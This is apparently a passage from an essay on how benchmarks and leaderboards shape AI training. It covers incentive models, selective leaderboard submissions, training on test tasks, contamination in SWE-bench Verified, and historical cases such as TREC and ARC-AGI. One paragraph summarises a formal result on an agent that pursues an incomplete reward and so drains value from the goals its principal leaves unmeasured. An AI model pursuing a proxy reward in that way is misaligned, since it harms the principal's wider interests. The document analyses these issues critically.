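Staff time and computing power push k upwards, because a week that an engineer or a chip spends on coding tasks cannot also be spent on honesty. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a game between AI developers. Each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics, pays a cost that depends on the total, and benefits when its model beats rivals' models in a weighted average of categories. If each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, investing in coding makes mathematics more expensive to improve, so k is positive. Giving coding more weight in that average makes coding improvements more valuable, other things being equal.

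Raman and colleagues also studied ratings of 422 models from LM Arena, a website where users vote between models' answers. If a developer trailed the leader by ten more points in one category than in another, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points in the first, after adjusting for the developer's usual gains in the category and the general trend. Developers may have been working on their visible weaknesses, but the same pattern would appear if catching up is simply easier than leading, and the researchers do not conclude that evaluation causes it. Every category in the data had a public rating, so we cannot tell whether unrated abilities improved less.

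General training pulls k the other way. A larger or better-trained base model may improve at many things at once, so a developer that pays for one to climb a coding leaderboard may also get better legal reasoning at little extra cost. How far gains spread this way is an empirical question. The benefit must also reach the developer. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that only complementarity in the agent's costs affects the best bonus. Society may value honesty more in a more capable model, but that gives a developer no extra reason to work on honesty unless someone pays more for it.

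A company can raise a model's benchmark score by improving the model generally or by training it for that benchmark. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) assume that each model has a general quality that raises its score, and that developers can add training aimed at one benchmark. The reward depends on rank, so a developer just behind a rival has reason to train a little more for the test, and the rival then has reason to respond. They prove that under current rules this competition generally has no stable outcome. Because they hold general quality fixed, the proof doesn't show whether developers sacrifice it for benchmark-specific training.

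Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol, tune-before-test, that can nearly remove the incentive. The evaluator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. Narrow preparation is then hardly worthwhile, and improving general quality becomes the practical way to rise in the ranking. So the same benchmark can encourage either competing or shared investment, depending on how the evaluator runs it.

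Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, consider a more extreme case, in which the developer is rewarded only for the published score, so b₂ is zero. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks that leaves out some of what matters can't guarantee the best result for society, even if no test item leaks. Drawing tasks at random from a private set does better, because the developer then has reason to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. This advantage fades as repeated rounds reveal what the evaluator tends to ask. But companies also earn money from customers, who notice some failures that no benchmark covers, so b₂ is probably above zero for many abilities. It could be close to zero for a safety property whose failures are rare or hard for users to see.

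Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer with two workers should give one the hardest-to-measure tasks, with weak bonuses, and the other the easiest-to-measure tasks, with strong bonuses. An AI company can similarly give hard-to-score work to a team that it doesn't judge by benchmarks. This protects the team's time, but the teams still share a computing budget, and the executives who divide it still have an incentive to favor measured work. The school in the model can also lower the bonus if it sees higher-order teaching suffer. Nobody can do the same for a benchmark, because the reward for a top score comes from customers, investors and the press, few of whom consider the unmeasured tasks when they set it.

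### Crowding under the streetlight

The multitask model assumes that people know roughly what their effort will achieve. Researchers often don't, and they may crowd around whatever already has data, like a man who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, working paper, 2024, revised 2025) studies this with a model, a laboratory experiment and data on genetics.

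In one of the paper's numerical examples, five researchers face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. There are two rounds, everyone sees the first round's results before the second, and any number of researchers can each collect a project's full value. With no data at the start, the researchers spread out across the five projects and then move to the best one. Under the paper's formula, each researcher gets an average of 14.6 over the two rounds, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15.

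Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who picks it twice earns 12. Someone who first tries an unknown project expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, because they can switch to the 6 if the unknown project is worth less. That totals 11.4, so nobody explores, everyone earns 12 instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a 15. A lone explorer would have lost only 0.6 on average and raised the expected earnings of each of the other four by 1.8, but would have received none of that gain.

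In the experiment, 180 participants played a similar game in groups of five. They searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds, worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11. When the experimenters revealed a ruby at the start, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups became 56 percentage points less likely to find one. Their payoffs fell by only about 5%, because a ruby is still worth a fair amount. Revealing a diamond raised payoffs by 44.5% of the maximum possible, and revealing a topaz had no clear effect.

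Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a ruby no longer lowered payoffs, but groups still explored less. When only the first player to choose a mountain could profit, revealing a ruby had no effect on exploration or on finding diamonds.

Hoelzemann and colleagues used genetics data on 5,519 diseases. For each disease, they took the best gene target that scientists had found by 2000, and they counted a target as a breakthrough if the strength of its evidence was in the top tenth. Across all diseases, those with a promising but middling early target were 10.5 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than those with only weak early targets, with an average delay of 1.7 years. Their headline figure is 16 points, which matches the estimate for the quarter of diseases with the fewest investigators (16.5 points). In the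 quarter with the most investigators, the estimate is 4.4 points, but it is so uncertain that the true effect there could be as large as in the quarter with the fewest.

A disease with a middling early target might have no better one. To account for this, the study uses an instrument, a variable that influences the early finding but should have no other connection to later breakthroughs. The instrument is the share of middling genes among those of a disease's genes that have a counterpart in mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because they are cheaper to study. If many of them are middling, scientists are likely to find a middling target early because of convenience, not because of anything special about the disease.

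With this instrument, the estimated fall in the chance of a breakthrough is 60 percentage points. This isn't comparable with the 10.5, because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. There is also some doubt about the instrument, because the evidence score depends partly on how many sources support a link, so scientists' attention partly determines which genes count as middling. A further check supports at least the finding of a delay. Among diseases for which scientists had found a strong target by 2019, finding it still took longer when the early target was middling.

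Data on past attempts show which project brings rewards, whereas a benchmark shows which task will earn recognition but not which method will succeed at it. A leaderboard's record of winning methods is a closer analogue to such data. If researchers leave the risky alternatives to someone else, that would add to the pull towards familiar methods that Koch and Peterson describe. It would narrow the range of methods used on a benchmark more than the range of benchmarks chosen.

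Rewards in AI also differ from those in the study's basic model, where any number of people can profit from the same project. Only one entrant can top a leaderboard, and by the study's logic that rivalry should push some people towards less crowded tests, if others recognise those tests. A gem or a strong gene target is also easy to recognise once found, whereas someone who makes a model more honest may have no accepted way to prove it. The pull towards what is already measured could therefore be stronger in AI than in the experiment, though the study provides no evidence on this.

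### Diverted effort and Goodhart's law

Diverted effort is a different problem from the one Goodhart's law describes, although people often use the law to explain everything that goes wrong with benchmarks. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the literature on Goodhart's law studies how optimising a proxy can diverge from the intended goal. With diverted effort, the proxy can remain accurate. If a teacher drops creative writing to drill arithmetic, the pupils may get better at arithmetic, as their scores show, but lose out on creative writing, which the test was not meant to cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. Those scores could rise without any learning, so they were no longer a good proxy for the skill the test was meant to measure.

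Whether specialising in a measured task creates a Goodhart problem depends on what people take the score to represent. If a developer works only on Python bug repair, a bug-repair score remains a good measure of bug repair but becomes a worse measure of general usefulness. The Goodhart problem arises for anyone who uses the score to judge general usefulness. Truong and colleagues use the term in this wider sense when they describe specialisation in known tasks as a form of Goodhart's law.

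*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) connects the two problems in a formal model, where an agent with limited resources pursues a reward that covers only some of the attributes its principal values. The paper gives exact conditions under which endless pursuit of any such reward makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. The agent can cause this without faking the measured attributes, just by continuing to take resources from the unmeasured ones. Outcomes can improve if the principal is able to update the reward along the way.

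*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with this kind of mismatch. On average, the simulated benchmarks give more weight than users do to reasoning and coding, and less to communication early in a run and to safety late in it. Companies that follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix from the one users need. Making the tests private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues built the mismatch into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real benchmarks have one, and they present the results only as hypotheses.

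Held-out tasks can expose a score that no longer reflects the skill it is meant to measure, but they cannot detect diverted effort, which shows up only as a shortfall in other abilities. A better coding benchmark would correct the score but could divert even more effort from those abilities. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, a less noisy test justifies a larger bonus. If customers and investors likewise put more weight on a score they trust, tasks that compete with the benchmark for effort will lose more of it.

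## How does a score change what a frontier lab trains?

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to track severe risks from its models. The launch announcement placed the benchmark within the company's Preparedness Framework, a risk policy that treated the ability to complete software tasks without help as a key component of the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. A high score was therefore a reason for caution, but it was also good publicity, and by February 2026 the benchmark had become a standard metric in announcements of new frontier models. A company can raise its score in several ways, only some of which change the model.

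### Score tables and their readers

A company that publishes a benchmark score chooses how to run the test, and its choices can change the score of the same model. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark of that name, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Developers commonly drop tasks that don't run reliably on their own systems. If a model solved 75% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, leaving those out would raise its score from about 71.6% to 75%. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch itself leaves out 16 tasks, and removing them from one model's published results changed the score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

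The scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and shows it the output of its commands, matters more. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model can process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed. A company that improves its scaffold between two releases can therefore report progress that didn't come from training. Customers benefit from that progress only if the product they use has the same scaffold.

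Score tables can still influence training, because customers and investors read them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, observes that every model launch of the year came with a benchmark chart, but that buyers can learn from few of these charts whether the model will be better at their job. He argues that programming work has a built-in check, whereas buyers of AI for other office work cannot measure what they are getting. If he is right, a company whose coding scores far exceed its model's real ability should lose customers fairly quickly. Companies should be more tempted to train for the score alone in fields where customers have no such check.

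There is less evidence about investors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) states that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions but does not measure this influence. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, discusses how benchmarks and finance are connected.

### Choosing among candidates

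By the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a new model, each better at different things, and has to choose one to release. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide that choice. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's voting site. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that scored best.

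Some of the resulting gain is luck. If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and their scores vary at all by chance, the highest score will, on average, be higher than the score of any one version. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

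LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these scores lie within each other's margins of error, which were about 21 points either way. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this error. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals and the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will score about 6 points above its true score on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points above.

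Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena itself estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as users cast new votes. It nevertheless promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes were in.

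Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. They also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option, whereas LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test privately if there is capacity.

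The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the best in other respects. The programmer Simon Willison notes that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do better on the site, so a version can gain votes through its layout or length.

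The version a lab enters on a leaderboard may also differ from the one customers get. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but many users found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's explanation that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one it released. If so, the leaderboard influenced only the version Meta entered.

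When a company chooses among models it has already trained, a single round of selection cannot add an ability that none of them has. Selection could have a larger effect over many rounds if developers build each new set of candidates with the methods that produced earlier winners.

### Training on the test task

Benchmarks have a more direct effect when developers choose training data with them in mind. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the model to see the test's own questions. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of training data by the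 resulting models' benchmark scores.

To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two of the most prominent benchmarks of the time. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems that take several steps. They fitted the scores to the equation

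A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power that went into its main training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, which makes θ the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

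The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, as in the tune-before-test protocol described earlier. They used around 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and around 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and some that had been guessing made double-digit gains. The newer models' lead shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant, although 56 models are too few to show that it disappeared entirely.

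The newer models' lead might have disappeared for some other reason, such as training settings that happened to suit older models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate it. They gave the extra practice to copies of the older models and compared these copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and this lead also disappeared when both groups received further practice.

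Another experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense. Newer models showed no clear advantage over older ones in the usual format, where a model does not choose between lettered answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style lettered multiple choice, the newer models did better than the older ones. Because only the format had changed, the newer models were probably better at handling multiple choice, rather than remembering the answers.

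Skill at picking a letter from a list is real but of little use outside exams, so a rise in MMLU scores that comes from it is weak evidence of greater knowledge. But a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems has presumably become better at mathematics problems, which is what GSM8K was meant to measure. Training on the test task therefore does change abilities, though it undermines the conclusion that newer models had learned to get more out of the same computing power in general.

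The experiments also don't show why developers chose the data. They may have added mathematics because customers wanted it, in which case the benchmark only measured the result. The reports on Gemma and Llama 3 are better evidence of steering, because the developers of those models used benchmark scores to decide what went into the training data.

One precaution is to keep some tests away from the people who make these decisions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of openly documented language models, used one set of tests during development and held back another, labelled "unseen", whose task formats were worked out separately. The unseen set could reveal a model that had become used to the details of the development tests. It was less likely to reveal general practice at answering exam questions, because it included well-known public benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

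### Training on what voters ask

Developers can partly prepare for Chatbot Arena, even though it has no fixed questions, because some user prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with many old prompts can therefore predict some future ones, and the biggest companies have the most prompts. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%.

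The researchers tested the value of arena data by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena's users. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Share of arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
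|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 112%, comes from the increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the experiment is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had justified using ArenaHard by its rankings' 98.6% correlation with the site's. That correlation might not hold for a model trained on arena data, which could learn to give answers that appeal more to an AI judge than to people. So the experiment shows that training on arena prompts helps with new arena prompts, but the gain in human votes could be considerably smaller.

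Singh and colleagues take the lack of improvement on MMLU as a sign that the gains are specific to the arena. This is plausible, but MMLU tests academic knowledge, which chat prompts are unlikely to add much to. There was also little sign of harm, since the version with the most arena data lost only 0.6 points. A better comparison would have been a test of conversation with prompts from a different group of users.

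### Training environments

Reinforcement learning gives developers more choices about what to train on than the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained why in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Developers didn't have to think hard about which data to include in the first stage because they wanted all of it, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever said that the companies have teams that keep producing new training environments, and that "people take inspiration from the evals". Researchers want good scores on release day, so they ask what training would help with those tests.

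Sutskever thought this could help explain why models do well on difficult tests and then make basic mistakes, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models resemble the first.

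This is the most direct testimony that benchmarks shape training, but it is partly second-hand. Sutskever was describing other companies, and he introduced his account of their teams with "from what I hear". He said only that he thinks people inadvertently copy the evaluations. He also offered another explanation for the mistakes, that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused whatever the tasks are. Benchmarks could shape training at a leading lab without anyone there planning it, which makes their influence hard to document.

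Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If a company can raise most scores it is willing to pay for, its choice of benchmarks has a large influence on what it trains.

Some training tasks are close enough to benchmarks that researchers have to check for copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work through a computer's command line. The comparison covers identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that are the same in substance. A check like this helps rule out memorised answers as the reason for a higher score.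 It does not rule out steering, because a developer can write new tasks that train the same skills the benchmark tests. The resulting ability would be real, but the developer would have chosen it because of the benchmark.

Developers also buy training tasks from other companies. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (roughly, "Who sets, sells and marks the exam questions for large models?") describes how quickly this market grew in 2026. AfterQuery, which sells training data, was worth $300 million when it announced a funding round in April, and press reports put its value at $3.2 billion by September. Bespoke Labs, which sells training data and environments for agents, announced in July that it had raised $40 million in its first two funding rounds. A company such as Mercor, which sells both evaluations and training services, has a commercial reason to publish a benchmark that exposes a weakness in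 models and then sell the tasks that would correct it.

These sums show that investors expect developers to spend heavily on custom training material, but not how much of that material imitates public benchmarks. A developer might order accounting tasks because an accounting benchmark exists or because accountants are asking for a better product, and TMTPost's figures would be the same in both cases.

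### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In the year after SWE-bench Verified came out, the best score rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 74.9%, but over the following six months it reached only 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI largely blamed the benchmark, rather than the models, for the remaining failures.

For the audit described earlier, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these, the tests rejected correct repairs over details of the code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. One such task came from a change to SymPy that fixed three problems. The description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

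The 59.4% of audited tasks with serious flaws amount to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. However, the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement over the previous six months. We can't simply subtract those points from the improvement, because some passes may have been lucky guesses and earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks. But the comparison shows that little of the recent improvement needs to have come from better programming.

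The models probably passed some of those tasks from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and another model judged how much they revealed. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change, including the line numbers. This could have happened without anyone at Google intending it, since developers train on public code. Contamination is the clearest example of a score rising without the model getting any better at new problems.

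OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. It stopped reporting the scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's conclusion is somewhat stronger than its evidence, because the audit didn't estimate how much of the last 6 points came from memory. It also doesn't apply to the first year, when scores rose by more than 40 points. OpenAI still considers those early scores a strong signal of progress, although the repairs were already public then, so memory may have contributed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

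OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete repair. But many of Pro's tasks also turned out to be broken, as described earlier. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released another successor, FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept it.

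OpenAI trusted SWE-bench Verified as a measure for about 18 months, after which developers moved to harder tests of automated programming. If coding benchmarks steer training, the influence therefore probably comes from the steady supply of them rather than from any single one. The newer benchmarks may still change what developers train models to do. A model can pass unit tests with code that is clumsy or hard to maintain, but a high score on FrontierCode requires code that a maintainer would want to keep. Developers who want that score will need to reward such code in training.

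## Has introducing a benchmark ever been shown to speed progress?

Nobody has randomly given benchmarks to some research fields and withheld them from others, which would be the clearest test of their effect. The closest substitutes are government testing programmes, a survey of researchers who used one, and a few benchmarks on which scores changed suddenly.

### Shared tasks in speech, language and face recognition

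From the late 1980s, DARPA used benchmarks to direct research as well as measure it. In its shared tasks, several research groups worked on the same problem, such as transcribing speech or extracting facts from news reports, and tested their systems on the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, scored the results, which DARPA could use to decide what to fund next.

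Speech and language systems improved a great deal over the following decades. But DARPA paid for much of the research as well as the tests, and computers were getting faster at the same time, so the same funding might have produced much of the same progress without a common test. However, if Charles Wayne was right that shared tests were the way to win back funders who had lost faith, then the benchmarks contributed indirectly to some of that progress by helping to bring in the money.

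Face recognition has the same problem. The US Department of Defense spent over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a programme called FERET, which paid groups to develop algorithms, built a shared collection of photographs and ran tests on it. Researchers had mostly used their own small collections until then, so nobody could compare their accuracy figures. FERET fixed that, but there was no similar field that got the money without the tests. (The audits of face-analysis products in 2018 and 2019 do offer a comparison, between companies that the auditors named and companies that they did not.)

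### Asking researchers to imagine a world without TREC

Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) tried to estimate what would have happened without a benchmark in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. TREC is a yearly competition in information retrieval, the science behind search engines. Wayne had asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help build a large test collection for DARPA, and she persuaded the agency to share it. A test collection contains documents, queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The largest collection in common use before TREC had about 12,000 documents, while the first competition, in 1992, used about 750,000.

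Retrieval systems then improved quickly. One research group ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. The group's own system improved by 20% to 25% a year. The test stayed the same, so easier questions cannot explain the gain, but this is still only a before-and-after comparison.

Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International, under contract to NIST, compared the real world with one in which no programme like TREC existed. They thought another government agency might eventually have created one, but found no sign that anyone was publicly discussing it in the early 1990s. They advertised a survey through email lists, including TREC's own, and received 404 responses. They based their US estimates on the 93 American responses.

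On average, the respondents thought that people could find what they wanted on the web 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and that TREC had enabled 32% of this improvement. In the earlier notation, they put G₀ at 68% of G and the steering effect at 32%. Rowe and colleagues interpret the 215% improvement to mean that a search took about half as long. If so, a search in 2009 would have taken roughly a fifth longer without TREC. They calculate that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours using search engines over the decade.

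The 32% is an average of opinions from people who had reasons to think well of TREC. Over 95% had used its test collections, and about 83% had attended its workshops. Two-thirds worked at universities, where they would have seen little of how commercial search engines worked. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC's influence on web search was weaker from the early 2000s because its collections did not keep up with the amount of data search companies used. Most of the decade the respondents were judging falls in that period, so 32% may well be too high.

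Research presented at TREC was used in at least one commercial search engine. According to Varian, the computer scientist Eric Brewer based the Inktomi search engine on a formula from a TREC paper. But the formula's inventor might have published it elsewhere if TREC had not existed.

### What TREC was worth

Rowe and colleagues also estimated TREC's value in dollars. They had planned to ask researchers how much time and money TREC saved them, but researchers struggled to answer in early interviews. Many, particularly in companies, said their research would have been impossible without TREC and that they would probably have worked on something else. This supports the attention claim fairly directly, but it does not show that the work they chose produced better search engines than the work they would otherwise have done.

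The survey therefore used a bidding game. It asked respondents whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organisation's research, then raised the amount after a yes and lowered it after a no. The amount was

Y = X(M + N·R·V·P)

where X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC, M is the yearly fee for joining a data-sharing organisation (about $200,000 for a company or $20,000 for a university), N is the number of retrieval researchers, R is the share of them that the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. The game started with P at 50%.

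A respondent who could speak for all ten researchers at a company with five years of use would first be asked whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7 million. The next question would raise the figure to $6.1 million after a yes or lower it to $2.8 million after a no. Few people have a ready answer to such a question, so the opening figure, which came from the survey's designers, may have influenced the answers.

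From these answers, Rowe and colleagues estimated that every dollar invested in TREC returned between $3.35 and $5.07. The lower figure counts only the organisations that responded, and the higher one extrapolates to others. Both leave out the time people saved when searching the web, because the researchers did not think they could measure it well enough. The return is therefore an estimate of what retrieval researchers thought TREC was worth to them, not a dollar value for the 32%.

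Besides providing a benchmark, TREC organised workshops and published papers. Of those who used the test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, while 55% of workshop attendees said the same of the workshops. The benchmark was probably the larger part of TREC's value, but survey respondents were not asked to divide the 32% between the benchmark and TREC's other activities.

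### ImageNet as an event

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) estimated how the 2012 ImageNet contest changed who published at AI conferences. A neural network trained on graphics chips beat its rivals in that contest, which made deep learning suddenly popular. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, and compared the AI conferences with those in fields that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering. They used the trends at these other conferences to estimate who would have published at the AI conferences without the 2012 result.

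Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, a big change given that their average across all the conferences was only 23. The 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because a company that moved staff from software engineering to AI would publish more papers at one group of conferences and fewer at the other. The study also counts papers, so it shows who did the research, not how fast image recognition improved.

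The larger difficulty in drawing conclusions about benchmarks is identifying which event set off the rush. The ImageNet contest had already run in 2010 and 2011 without causing one, so the benchmark's arrival cannot be what changed in 2012. The new event was a striking result on the benchmark, which depended on neural networks, graphics chips and a dataset large enough to show what the two could do together. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the widening gap between institutions partly to unequal access to computing power. They support this with an analysis of the words in the papers, which suggests that large companies published more on deep learning than universities did.

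Without ImageNet, researchers might have taken longer to notice how well the method worked. But ImageNet would probably have attracted far less interest if graphics chips had not been available. To separate the two influences, a study would need fields that had the chips but no large benchmark, or a large benchmark but no chips. Ahmed and Wahed's data includes no such fields.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to redirect research. He thought the field was rewarding skills that models could acquire from huge amounts of training data, and he wanted researchers to work on systems that could learn new things from a few examples. Each puzzle in the first version shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

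For about five years, few people at leading AI companies paid much attention to ARC-AGI. Language models grew enormously during this time but still did badly on its puzzles. The benchmark had a clear target and automatic scoring from the beginning, but for years these were not enough to speed progress.

In 2024 a public competition offered prize money for progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark. On 20 December, two weeks after publishing the competition's results, ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, announced a breakthrough score by OpenAI's o3 model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes a significant rise in the benchmark's popularity over the past two years. So the prize may have drawn the attention that publication alone had not.

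It is much less clear that the prize caused the improvement. In the same year, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models also improved at mathematics and programming, so o3 would probably have done better on the puzzles even without the prize. As of March 2026, the latest models still performed poorly on the original puzzles when they answered without such reasoning, so the change of method mattered a great deal. There is little evidence that OpenAI developed it because of ARC-AGI.

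Scores on ARC-AGI have since risen very quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second, which came out in March 2025. In the third version, players have to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on this version and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same version.

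Part of that jump came from the scaffold. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and reached 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Even 62.7% is far above the earlier scores, and the main results come from non-public games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain them.

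OpenAI featured the 99.9% score in the opening paragraphs of its announcement, so a benchmark that the leading companies once largely ignored now gets their attention and helps sell their models. OpenAI says its settings for the test do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but it does not explain in the announcement how much the benchmark influenced training.

Each version has also lasted less time than the one before it. Companies working harder on these tests could explain this, but so could models improving faster at everything. ARC Prize describes a feedback loop in which the benchmark shapes advances in AI and those advances shape the next version of the benchmark.

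### FrontierMath Tier 4

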